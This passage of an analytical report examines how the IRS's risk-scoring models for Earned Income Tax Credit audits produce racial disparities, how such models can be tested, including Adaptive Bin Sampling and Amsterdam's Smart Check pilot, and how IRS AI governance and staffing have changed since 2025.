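| Total | | 1.748 |

Out of every 100,000 Black claimants, the oracle selects 2,309. The model selects 657 of them, plus 2,184 whom the oracle does not select. Out of every 100,000 other claimants, the oracle selects 1,230, and the model selects 218 of them, plus 875 whom the oracle does not select. In total, the model selects 2,841 Black claimants and 1,093 other claimants, a difference of 1,748. Most of that difference comes from the people whom only the model selects.

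The formula attributes less of the disparity to the target than the simple subtraction does. The subtraction uses the disparity that would remain if the model made no prediction errors, 1.079 points, while the formula uses the disparity that would remain if the model made errors in both groups at the rates for Black claimants, 0.283 points. The second figure is smaller because a model with those error rates misses most of the oracle's choices in both groups, and so reproduces only about a quarter of the oracle's disparity.

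A "false positive" here is anyone the model selected who was outside the 1.45 percent of claimants with the largest overclaims. Such a person can still have overclaimed, as about 85 percent of the people this model selected had for some credit. A group with many overclaims just below the oracle's cutoff will have more false positives even if the data are equally good for everyone. A gap in false positive rates is therefore a reason to examine the data, but it doesn't prove that they are biased.

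Which group the model appears to treat worse also depends on the error measure. Black claimants' false positive rate was two and a half times that of others. But the oracle would have left out about 77 percent of the Black claimants the model selected, compared with 80 percent of the others it selected. By that measure, the model was slightly more accurate for Black claimants. An agency should choose its error measure before it sees the results.

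The actual disparity in IRS audits of EITC claimants, 1.96 points, was also well above the credit oracle's. Elzayn and colleagues found that a racial gap in audit rates remained among claimants who had overclaimed similar amounts, so the target was probably not the only cause. But the IRS combined several selection programs with fixed rules and quotas, and these may have contributed to the excess over the oracle along with prediction errors.

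### Tracing errors to the data

The next step is to find which inputs produce the errors. The Dependent Database (DDb) includes a measure of whether a claimed child is likely to fail the residence or relationship test. Elzayn and colleagues compared this measure with the findings of random research audits of EITC claimants with dependents.

| | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk according to the research audit | 29% | 19% |
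| High risk according to the DDb | 11% | 6% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 3% |
| False negative rate | 76% | 84% |

The measure missed most of the doubtful claims in both groups. It wrongly flagged Black claimants more often and missed their errors less often, and both differences raise their audit rate. Some of the misses were returns with no risk indicator in the DDb, which the researchers counted as not high risk.

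Birth records may explain part of the pattern. The father's Social Security number was missing from the records of 53.6 percent of children claimed by Black filers, compared with 36.9 percent for other filers. The mother's number was missing about equally often for the two groups, at 15.0 and 15.5 percent.

Suppose two unmarried men each claim a daughter who lives with them. One was married to his daughter's mother when the girl was born, so the birth record names him. The other was not married to the mother, and his daughter's record names no father. Both men are entitled to the claim, but the IRS's software can confirm only the first man's relationship to his daughter. Fathers are more likely to appear on the record if the parents were married, and Black parents have lower marriage rates, so this problem will affect Black fathers more often. The problem is also consistent with the large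 audit disparity among unmarried men who claim dependents.

The missing records do not prove that this happened, because the IRS keeps secret how its score treats a blank. Agency staff could check by comparing risk scores with auditors' findings, separately by race, for randomly audited returns with no father on record. If valid claims with a blank receive high scores, the model may be counting missing information against the taxpayer, even though a blank is a much weaker reason for suspicion than a record that names someone else as the father.

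Custody records need the same check. Earlier research found substantial inaccuracies in them, but Elzayn and colleagues had no direct evidence of whether those inaccuracies differed by race.

An agency can also retrain the model without certain inputs. Elzayn and colleagues took the 20 most important inputs to their credit model and measured how strongly each was associated with race. Six were distributed markedly unevenly by race. At the IRS's actual audit rate, a model trained without those six found about as much underreporting as the original, with a substantially smaller racial disparity.

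This can happen because a model's overall accuracy depends on every return, while the agency audits only the highest-ranked ones. An input may help distinguish a $300 overclaim from a $900 one without helping to identify the $6,000 overclaims that the agency would audit. Removing that input makes the predictions worse on average but barely changes the amount that audits find.

The researchers' model only approximates the IRS's, and they chose the six inputs after examining the same pool of returns, so the result does not mean that the IRS should drop those inputs. An agency that tries removing inputs should choose them using one set of returns and measure the effect on another. It should also check whether the remaining inputs reproduce the effect of those it removed.

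### Checking the recorded outcomes

All these tests compare the model's predictions with what auditors found, so they can't be more reliable than those findings. Unanswered mail audits are one weakness, because the IRS records them as adjustments, which lowers the no-change rate.

Here is an invented comparison of two models, each used for 1,000 mail audits.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
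| Taxpayer replied, return changed | 400 | 325 |
| Taxpayer replied, no change | 200 | 175 |
| No reply, claim disallowed | 400 | 500 |
| Official no-change rate | 20% | 17.5% |
| No-change rate among those who replied | 33% | 35% |

Model 2 has the better official rate, but only because more of the people it selected did not reply. Among the people who replied, it did slightly worse.

The agency can measure the uncertainty in its results by calculating the lowest and highest possible no-change rates for each model. Model 1's true rate is 20 percent if every unanswered claim was wrong and 60 percent if every one was valid. The range for Model 2 is 17.5 to 67.5 percent, so these audits cannot show which model is better.

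The follow-up sample in the specimen objective would narrow the range. Suppose staff reach 100 of the people who did not reply under Model 1 and find that 30 had valid claims. The best estimate is then that 120 of the 400 claims were valid, which raises the no-change rate to 32 percent. The agency should make this calculation for each group it monitors, because response rates differ by race.

Random research audits are a better standard, but they miss much of the evasion at the highest incomes, so a model can match the auditors' findings closely and still miss the same evasion. When the IRS estimates total unpaid tax, it adjusts statistically for evasion that auditors fail to detect. Henderson and colleagues left these adjustments out of their experiment.

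Elzayn and colleagues expect this to be a smaller problem for EITC claimants, because the known inaccuracies are concentrated among people with the highest incomes. It may still matter, though. If a claimant has hidden a profitable cash business, even a thorough auditor may miss some of the income, and the oracle for total underreporting would then rank that claimant too low.

Errors are more likely to come from research auditors rejecting valid child claims for lack of documents. If this happens more often to Black parents, a comparison with research audits will understate how often the model wrongly flags them. To check, the agency could have a second examiner review a sample of rejected claims and accept other evidence, such as a statement from a neighbor or landlord.

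### Continuing to audit some returns at random

An agency that audits only the highest-ranked returns can count its false positives, but it can't count its false negatives because nobody examines the returns where the model missed an error. To find those errors, it also has to audit some returns that the model ranks as low risk. These audits are unpopular because they burden many people who have done nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues, whose team included IRS staff, reported that the number of random research audits had been falling and that the IRS was under pressure to cut it further.

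They asked whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure the average error in the whole population. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows for a budget of K audits:

1. A random forest learns from past audits and predicts the adjustment on each new return.
2. The agency can select a small number of returns with the highest predictions outright.
3. A formula converts the remaining predictions into scores between 0 and 1. One version is 1 / (1 + exp(−α(r − κ))), where r is the predicted adjustment and κ is the K-th highest prediction. A larger α concentrates the audits on risky returns, and an α near zero makes selection almost random.
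4. The program sorts returns into bins with similar scores.
5. To choose each audit, it draws a bin at random, favoring bins with higher average scores, and then draws a return from that bin at random.

Each return's probability of selection, p, is known, so dividing each audit result by p corrects for having chosen risky returns more often. A return with a 1 in 90 chance of selection then counts as 90 returns.

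Suppose an agency has 1,000 returns. The 100 risky ones have an average error of $5,000 and the other 900 have an average error of $500, so the true average is $950. The agency audits 50 of the risky returns and 10 of the others. The plain average of its results would be about $4,250. With the correction, each risky return it audited counts as two and each of the others as 90, which gives

(50 × 2 × $5,000 + 10 × 90 × $500) / 1,000 = $950.

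The weakness of this method is that a few audits can strongly affect the estimate. If one of the ten safer returns had an error of $9,500 instead of $500, the estimate would rise by $810.

The researchers tested the method in the simulation described earlier, which selected 600 returns a year, and repeated the test on 20 subsamples of the data. The table shows bias, which is how far the average estimate was from the truth, and spread, which is the standard deviation of the estimates across the repetitions, both as percentages of the true average error.

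| How returns are selected | Tax found | Bias | Spread | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
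| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The amounts of tax found in the first five rows differ by no more than the margin of error. Choosing only the returns with the highest predictions raised as much money as any other method but gave a poor estimate of the average error, because the model was trained mainly on risky returns. Adaptive Bin Sampling nearly eliminated that bias with little or no loss of revenue.

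Its estimates still varied a lot, with a spread of 24.5 percent, so about a third of them would miss the true value by more than a quarter. Using 25 times as many audits would reduce the spread to roughly a fifth of its size. An agency with 15,000 audits to assign could therefore use the method much more safely than one with 600.

The experiment also assumed that every selected return would get a full research audit, rather than a mail audit of one or two items. If the IRS merged its random and operational audits, it would have to examine some returns more thoroughly than it does now, or limit the estimate to the issues it checked. Until it solves that problem, a separate random sample is a safer way to test a model. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the IRS was incorporating this and related research into its selection methods.

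### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few agencies test a model thoroughly once it is in use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency's system using five years of decisions, reports a shortage of independent evaluations of deployed systems. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, is an unusually well-documented exception. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analyzed the model with the city's cooperation and described the analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

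Smart Check flagged applications as "investigation worthy" using 15 pieces of information, which did not include gender or ethnic background. Staff reviewed each flagged application, and investigators could then ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations.

The city trained the model on past investigations, which raised the selective labels problem. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while staff had been flagging only about 7 percent of people. The city also acknowledged that the label depended on subjective judgment.

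Before using the model for real decisions, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model show how much the choice of fairness measure matters.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
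| Share of applicants with no problem who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had no problem | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. These figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were investigation worthy, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch applicants. When groups differ like this, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot treat them equally by every such measure at once.

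The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then changed the weight of each past case in training. Among cases that were worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among the other cases. Non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the new weights nearly closed this gap on the test applications. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the last measure grew, as did the false positive gap between full-time parents and other people.

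Such side effects are common. In experiments with six kinds of classifier, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that reweighting raised false negative rates by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points in groups where the predicted event was more common, while benefiting groups where it was less common. A city that looks only at wrongly flagged people would not notice the rise in false negatives.

In the summer of 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that one would find a problem barely changed.

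The rise in investigations is easier to explain than the reversal. Suppose a model catches 60 percent of the applications with problems and wrongly flags 30 percent of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications have problems, it flags 450, and two thirds of those flags are correct. If only 70 have problems, it flags 321, and 13 percent are correct. A model trained on a pool full of suspicious cases therefore needs a higher cutoff when it screens everyone. A higher cutoff would have flagged fewer people, but it might not have removed the new bias.

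A project summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, is more favorable. It states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and reduced false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The reported drop in false positives is hard to reconcile with the newsroom's findings, since more investigations with about the same success rate would mean more fruitless ones. Lighthouse Reports gives more detail, but its figures come from totals that the city calculated, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

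The city's entry for *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register shows the danger of relying on tests done before launch. In the entry, the city says that the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. Both claims date from before the pilot. They remain in the entry, which the city last edited in September 2025, although the model is now listed as out of use.

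According to both accounts, the alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. A council of residents and interest groups had advised against the model in March 2022, partly because it used year of birth. The developers responded by removing potentially discriminatory inputs but went ahead with the pilot.

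### Deciding in advance when to stop

Like Amsterdam, a tax agency should try its model without consequences for anyone before using it for real, and should have a condition that could end the project. But Amsterdam's pilot had a serious flaw. The model screened every application, so no group of applicants went through the old process at the same time, and the city could not tell whether a change came from the model or from a different mix of applicants.

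The IRS could avoid this by randomly dividing a year's EITC returns into two halves. The existing system would select audits from one half and the new model from the other, with the same number of examiner hours for each. Staff would also audit a small random sample of each half to look for errors that the systems missed.

Before the trial begins, the agency should write down the results that would end it. It could reuse the limits that trigger a review under the specimen objective. During a trial, crossing one of these limits would trigger the review and also stop the new model from selecting anyone else until the review was finished.

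The agency also has to decide how often to check the results. If it tests 12 monthly batches separately and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is about 46 percent. It could set a stricter standard for the monthly checks and save the main comparison for the end of the year.

A small trial may give only a rough estimate of a racial gap in audit results. Suppose the new model selects 2,000 claimants for audit, 400 of them Black, and the no-change rate is 25 percent for Black claimants and 20 percent for others. The 95 percent confidence interval for the five-point gap runs from 0.3 to 9.7 points, so the true difference could be trivial or very large. Quadrupling the number of audits would narrow the interval to between 2.7 and 7.3 points. In practice both intervals would be wider, because the IRS would have to estimate each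 person's race.

The rules must therefore cover inconclusive results. Amsterdam required certainty that the model would not discriminate unintentionally, which no pilot of a few months could have provided. A tax agency could instead require the whole confidence interval for the difference between groups to fall below a stated limit. If a trial was inconclusive, the agency would keep the old system and could decide whether a larger trial was worth the cost.

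## How the IRS has set and revised its audit priorities

Someone in authority must approve both a written objective and a rule for ending a trial. Congress, the White House, the Treasury and successive IRS commissioners have shared that authority. Few of them have stated what audits of EITC claimants should maximize, but their decisions about funding, staffing and reporting have often determined it indirectly.

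### Dedicated money for EITC enforcement

An IRS study released in 1997 found that taxpayers had claimed about $4.4 billion more in EITC than they were entitled to for tax year 1994, roughly a quarter of the total claimed. Many Republicans in Congress already wanted to cut the credit, which President Clinton had expanded. Their compromise kept the credit and funded more enforcement. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 authorized $716 million over five years for EITC compliance alone.

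Congress and the White House had therefore decided which errors would get extra attention, though not how the IRS should rank the claims. Their evidence showed that the credit had a high error rate, but not whether spending the same money elsewhere would have recovered more tax. Official error rates since 2003 are not obviously lower than in 1994, but nobody knows what they would have been without the audits.

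In a 2015 report, GAO recommended that the Wage and Investment division, which handled most EITC audits, define its audit objectives. Without clear objectives, the division could not tell from its audit counts whether it had picked the right returns.

In 2019, IRS Commissioner Charles Rettig justified audits of Earned Income Tax Credit recipients to Senator Ron Wyden as the "most efficient use of available IRS examination resources", according to NYU Law. This reasoning is close to ranking returns by tax adjustment per dollar of audit cost, which favors cheap mail audits.

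The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the IRS almost $80 billion in extra funding over several years. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, directed the agency not to use it to raise audit rates above historical levels for households with incomes under $400,000. Her directive limited how many of these households the IRS could audit, but it didn't specify what the agency should look for among EITC claimants, nearly all of whom have incomes below that threshold.

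### The commissioner's letters to the Senate

Daniel Werfel became commissioner in March 2023, soon after the working paper by Elzayn and colleagues appeared. Before his confirmation, he had promised to release a report on racial disparities in audits within his first 60 days. In May he sent a three-page letter of initial findings to Wyden, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee.

Werfel wrote that these findings supported the conclusion that the IRS may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. He cited the working paper's estimate that the audit rate for Black taxpayers was three to five times the rate for other taxpayers, but gave no figure from the agency's own research. He also wrote that the IRS was evaluating changes to its selection methods, such as "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims".

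That change would replace the credit target with something closer to total underreporting. In the simulations, making that switch reversed the racial disparity. Werfel's wording also suggests that the existing system concentrated on overclaims, although he mentioned it only as an example and did not describe the model.

In a September 2023 letter, also signed by Werfel, the IRS made firmer commitments. Its internal work with the Treasury had by then validated the research's general findings. The IRS said it would substantially reduce mail audits focused on four refundable credits, including the EITC, in fiscal year 2024. It had already changed how its automated risk scores used information about where children live. It was piloting two other ways of selecting EITC cases and promised to publish the results.

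Werfel wrote that, according to the agency's tests, the new scoring would both raise the return on investment and reduce disparities. He gave no figures for either effect, so senators could not check the claim. The September letter does not mention the broader target from May or describe the two pilots. The Senate Finance Committee's *Readout of Briefing with IRS Commissioner Werfel* later reported that he had confirmed the disparity and that the agency had begun changing its algorithms.

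Neither letter mentions a study of whether mail audits can find unreported business income. That question matters a great deal for the broader target, because most EITC audits selected under it in the simulations were of business returns.

The promised cut in audits would narrow the gap in audit rates between Black and other filers. To change the ratio of those rates among EITC claimants, the IRS would have to change which claimants it picks. If it had halved its EITC audits for tax year 2014 and chosen them in the same way, the weighting estimates imply that the audit rate would have fallen from 1.24 to about 0.75 percent for Black filers and from 0.43 to about 0.34 percent for others. The gap would have shrunk by about half, to 0.4 percentage points, but the IRS would still have audited Black EITC claimants at 2.9 times the rate of other claimants.

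### EITC audits since 2014

Audits of EITC claimants had been falling long before Werfel's letters. This table's counts for 2020 and 2021 are estimates calculated from rounded official rates and numbers of claims.

| Tax year | Audits of EITC claimants | Share of claims audited |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 410,000 | 1.45% |
| 2020 | About 260,000 | 1.0% |
| 2021 | About 220,000 | 0.7% |

EITC claimants' share of all individual audits fell from about half for 2014 to 44 percent for 2021, a much smaller drop than in the number of claimants audited. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, the audit rate for tax year 2021 was 0.9 percent for people with incomes between $1 million and $5 million, only slightly above the rate for EITC claimants. It was 6.6 percent for people with incomes of $10 million or more.

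Taxpayers filed most of their 2021 returns in 2022, so these figures cannot show the effect of changes made in late 2023. TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general for the IRS, has since reported that the IRS reduced audits of refundable credits. The IRS opened about 264,000 audits of individuals with incomes of $400,000 or less in fiscal year 2025, according to TIGTA's August 2026 report on enforcement trends, as cited in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). Even if all of these were audits of EITC claimants, the number would be about 36 percent below the 2014 figure.

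The true number must be lower, because this income group also includes most other taxpayers. But the figure does not show how much of the fall came from Werfel's decision and how much from the loss of staff in 2025.

It is even less clear what happened to the racial disparity, because the published estimates end with tax year 2018, before the new risk scores, the two pilots and the cut in credit audits. The IRS may have reduced the disparity considerably, or it may only have audited fewer people in the same proportions. It could find out by repeating the earlier calculation for returns filed since 2023.

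### Federal policy since 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked a 2021 executive order that had told agencies to assess whether their programs treated racial groups equitably. That order had prompted the Treasury's research on race and taxes. He also revoked a February 2023 order that told agencies to protect the public from "algorithmic discrimination". NYU Law had cited the 2023 order when it called for changes to audit selection.

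Another order, from April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A rule has a disparate impact when it falls more heavily on one group without mentioning that group, as happened with EITC audits. The order concerns legal liability and does not forbid the IRS to measure its audit rates by race. But officials who want to repeat that measurement no longer have the support of a presidential order, and the general policy now discourages this kind of analysis.

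The same administration kept some requirements for testing AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, setting minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. It can apply even if an employee makes the final decision. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterward, and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data quality and possible effects on civil rights.

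The assessment must state the system's purpose, so it could supply part of the written objective that GAO asked for in 2015. However, the memo does not specify which goal an agency should choose, and it omits an explicit requirement from earlier guidance to check for unequal effects on demographic groups. An IRS team could document that its model accurately finds credit overclaims without considering whether they are the right target.

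Some older scoring systems may also fall outside the rules on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that federal guidance required agencies to list every regression model in their AI inventories in 2023 but not in 2024. A simple weighted score can determine who gets audited just as a complex model can, so a system's effect on taxpayers is a better reason to test it than its complexity.

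### Fewer auditors and less audit revenue

While these policies were changing, the IRS shrank from about 103,000 employees in January 2025 to 74,000 at the start of 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). In TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), the acting inspector general warned that a 25 percent decrease in the workforce might worsen some of the agency's management problems. Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the IRS has since hired more than 4,000 people, but its headcount has barely changed.

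These figures from the August 2026 TIGTA report, as Taxgirl gives them, show what happened to enforcement.

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Audits started, individuals above $400,000 | 35,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 |
| Audits started, individuals at or below $400,000 | More than 329,000 | 329,000 | 264,000 |
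| Partnership audits started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Additional tax proposed by auditors | $31.9 billion | $29.0 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |

The two rows for individuals imply that audit starts fell by 21 percent in 2025, but Taxgirl also reports an overall fall of 30 percent. The counts may not cover the same audits, so the fall itself is more certain than its size.

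The table allows a partial check of Werfel's promise to move resources toward high earners, partnerships and large corporations. Audits of individuals with incomes above $400,000 rose by about two thirds in fiscal year 2024, as he had intended, and were still above their 2023 level a year later. Partnership audits fell, mostly in 2024, before the staff cuts. TIGTA attributes the decline to a reorganization, staff moves and training delays, as well as the later cuts.

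Audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion in fiscal year 2025. The cuts explain only part of the drop, because an audit can take years to close and produce revenue. TIGTA expects the effects of the cuts to become clearer over time. By January 10, 2026, audit and collection staff had fallen further, to 17,517. The extra enforcement money from the 2022 act ran out on December 31, 2025, and the agency expected to spend $5.1 billion on enforcement in fiscal year 2026, down from $7.2 billion.

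The staff losses also changed which returns the IRS could audit. Officials in the division for small businesses and the self-employed told TIGTA that they had paused new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September, because they didn't know what resources they would have. During those months, a high score would not have led that division to open an audit of the plumber in the earlier example, and this required no change to a model's target.

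In fiscal year 2025, additional tax proposed in mail audits rose from $6.0 billion to $7.7 billion, while the amount from field audits continued to fall. Mail audits also cover taxpayers who don't claim the EITC, so the increase does not show that the IRS returned to EITC audits. But the shift toward mail audits does show that an agency losing experienced examiners can drift toward simpler cases, regardless of its leaders' stated priorities.

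### Which AI tools select audits

GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from the 10 the IRS reported in 2022. Of the 126, 59 were meant to make internal operations more efficient, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 24 with taxpayer services. Most were still in development.

The tools that help select audits are mainly in the compliance group, where 18 of the 43 were in operation. They search tax returns and other data for unusual or risky cases. Most give an IRS official a risk score or recommendation, and the official decides whether to open an audit or investigation. The IRS also had four tools for setting work priorities, one of them in operation. Some of these four look for the returns most likely to be noncompliant, so they could reasonably belong in the compliance group.

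At the top of the income range, AI helped the IRS identify 75 of the largest US partnerships for examination, according to Werfel's September 2023 letter. More recently, the agency paid the software company Palantir $1.8 million under a case-selection contract that tested three AI models, according to a Tax Notes report cited by Money. Neither source explains what the models predict.

The public record is incomplete. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's latest inventory lists 61 IRS uses. GAO found another 65 in the June 2025 internal list that the agency could withhold as sensitive or as research. The internal list was also missing some tools, including several that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases, and more than a quarter of its entries lacked an explanation of how the tool was supposed to benefit the agency.

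Only about a third of the IRS's AI uses in GAO's count were for compliance and fraud. The rest include chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions, software that translates old computer code, and programs that read paper forms. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes the public inventory as overwhelmingly focused on enforcement, but GAO's count is fuller and does not support that description.

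A tool announced in November 2026 is also meant for use after selection. Jim Clifford, an IRS official responsible for return integrity, told a technology conference that the agency was piloting an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) summarizes the plan. Existing models flag unusual returns and compare them with other data. The agent would then organize the correspondence, read and summarize the pages a taxpayer sends in, and assemble a case file for an employee, who would make the decision.

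A tool that summarizes taxpayers' documents doesn't choose whom to investigate, but it could affect later selection. Suppose a taxpayer sends a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer, and the summary leaves out the letter. If the employee relies on the summary and rejects her evidence, the agency records a problem where there may have been none. A model trained on that record would be more likely to select taxpayers like her. The agency could limit this risk by keeping the original documents in the file and having staff check a sample of summaries against them.

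### Missing test records

In September 2026, TIGTA reported on how the IRS manages AI. It reviewed five AI use cases and found that one had documents describing its testing procedures in detail, while the other four had no testing documents (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

Program managers and data scientists told TIGTA that they had checked the data and considered whether it suited each use. But TIGTA found that the IRS's research division had not made it a priority to document or standardize these checks, and warned that this could lead to inaccurate or biased output. Without records, a new employee cannot repeat the checks, and an outsider cannot tell what they covered.

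Bracken's article does not name the five systems, so the finding may not apply to the models that select EITC audits. Five cases are also too few to estimate how common the problem is across the agency.

The IRS agreed with TIGTA's recommendation to standardize and document its data checks, and said it had already done so. It also agreed to follow the budget office's rules and to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, about seven months after M-25-21's April deadline for agencies to put its minimum practices in place. The IRS's own AI policy also requires independent reviews of all high-impact uses.

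The IRS's research division told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, and the team that oversees AI across the agency had lost more than three quarters of its staff. GAO also found that nobody was responsible for managing AI investments across the IRS, and that the agency had no process for checking whether those investments served its goals. GAO recommended that each AI project report how it supports those goals. The IRS agreed to this recommendation, which resembles the one GAO made about audit objectives in 2015.

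### The dispute over a smaller IRS

The Trump administration argues that technology can make up for a smaller staff. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House hearing in May 2025 that "smarter IT" and "this AI boom" could improve tax collection. Frank Bisignano, the first chief executive of the IRS, has promoted an "AI-first IRS" and said there is "no staffing shortage here", as quoted by Common Dreams. The IRS told The Washington Times that it adjusts staffing to its approved budget and to taxpayers' demands.

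Some of the evidence supports their position. Taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal year 2025, and the IRS's headcount is "consistent with historical staffing", according to a statement quoted in Heckman (2026), *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*. Revenue from all enforcement fell only 5 percent, to $93.8 billion. Most of that came from collecting debts the IRS already knew about, which requires far fewer auditors than finding unreported income.

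None of these totals shows that audits have become better targeted. Tax collections can reach a record because incomes and prices have risen, and the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* attributes the increase since 2023 largely to individual income tax. Collections per employee rose sharply in some units, but TIGTA cautions that this is probably because automated notices restarted and because it counted staff after the cuts. The number of experienced employees also matters, and TIGTA found that many had left.

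Critics of the IRS staff cuts focus on lost tax revenue. In an interview published in Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026), Natasha Sarin, a former adviser to Yellen, argues that cutting the agency is "not a money-saving proposition" because the IRS then collects less tax. The Yale Budget Lab, which she leads, has estimated that the cuts could reduce revenue by $323 billion over ten years, according to CBS News. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, told reporters that the richest Americans benefit most when the IRS has too few auditors.

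The recent figures support the critics' general point more than their precise forecast. Audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion in 2025, more than the $2.1 billion cut in enforcement spending planned for 2026. The comparison is rough because the amounts cover different years and staff cuts were not the only reason revenue fell. The ten-year estimate also depends on how many people start underreporting once they expect fewer audits, which nobody can observe yet.

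Testing the administration's case fairly would require comparing audits opened after the cuts with earlier audits of the same type. If targeting has improved, the newer audits should find more tax per examiner hour, and a smaller share should find nothing, with audits where the taxpayer never replied counted separately. The $26.8 billion that auditors proposed in 2025 can't be used for this test because many of those audits began when the agency had more staff.

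The staff losses may also prevent the better targeting that is supposed to compensate for them. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would leave them with less data to train new models or update old ones, for example after a change in tax law. One official in the research division said the agency might not deploy a model for prioritizing returns because it might no longer have the staff to audit the returns the model selected.
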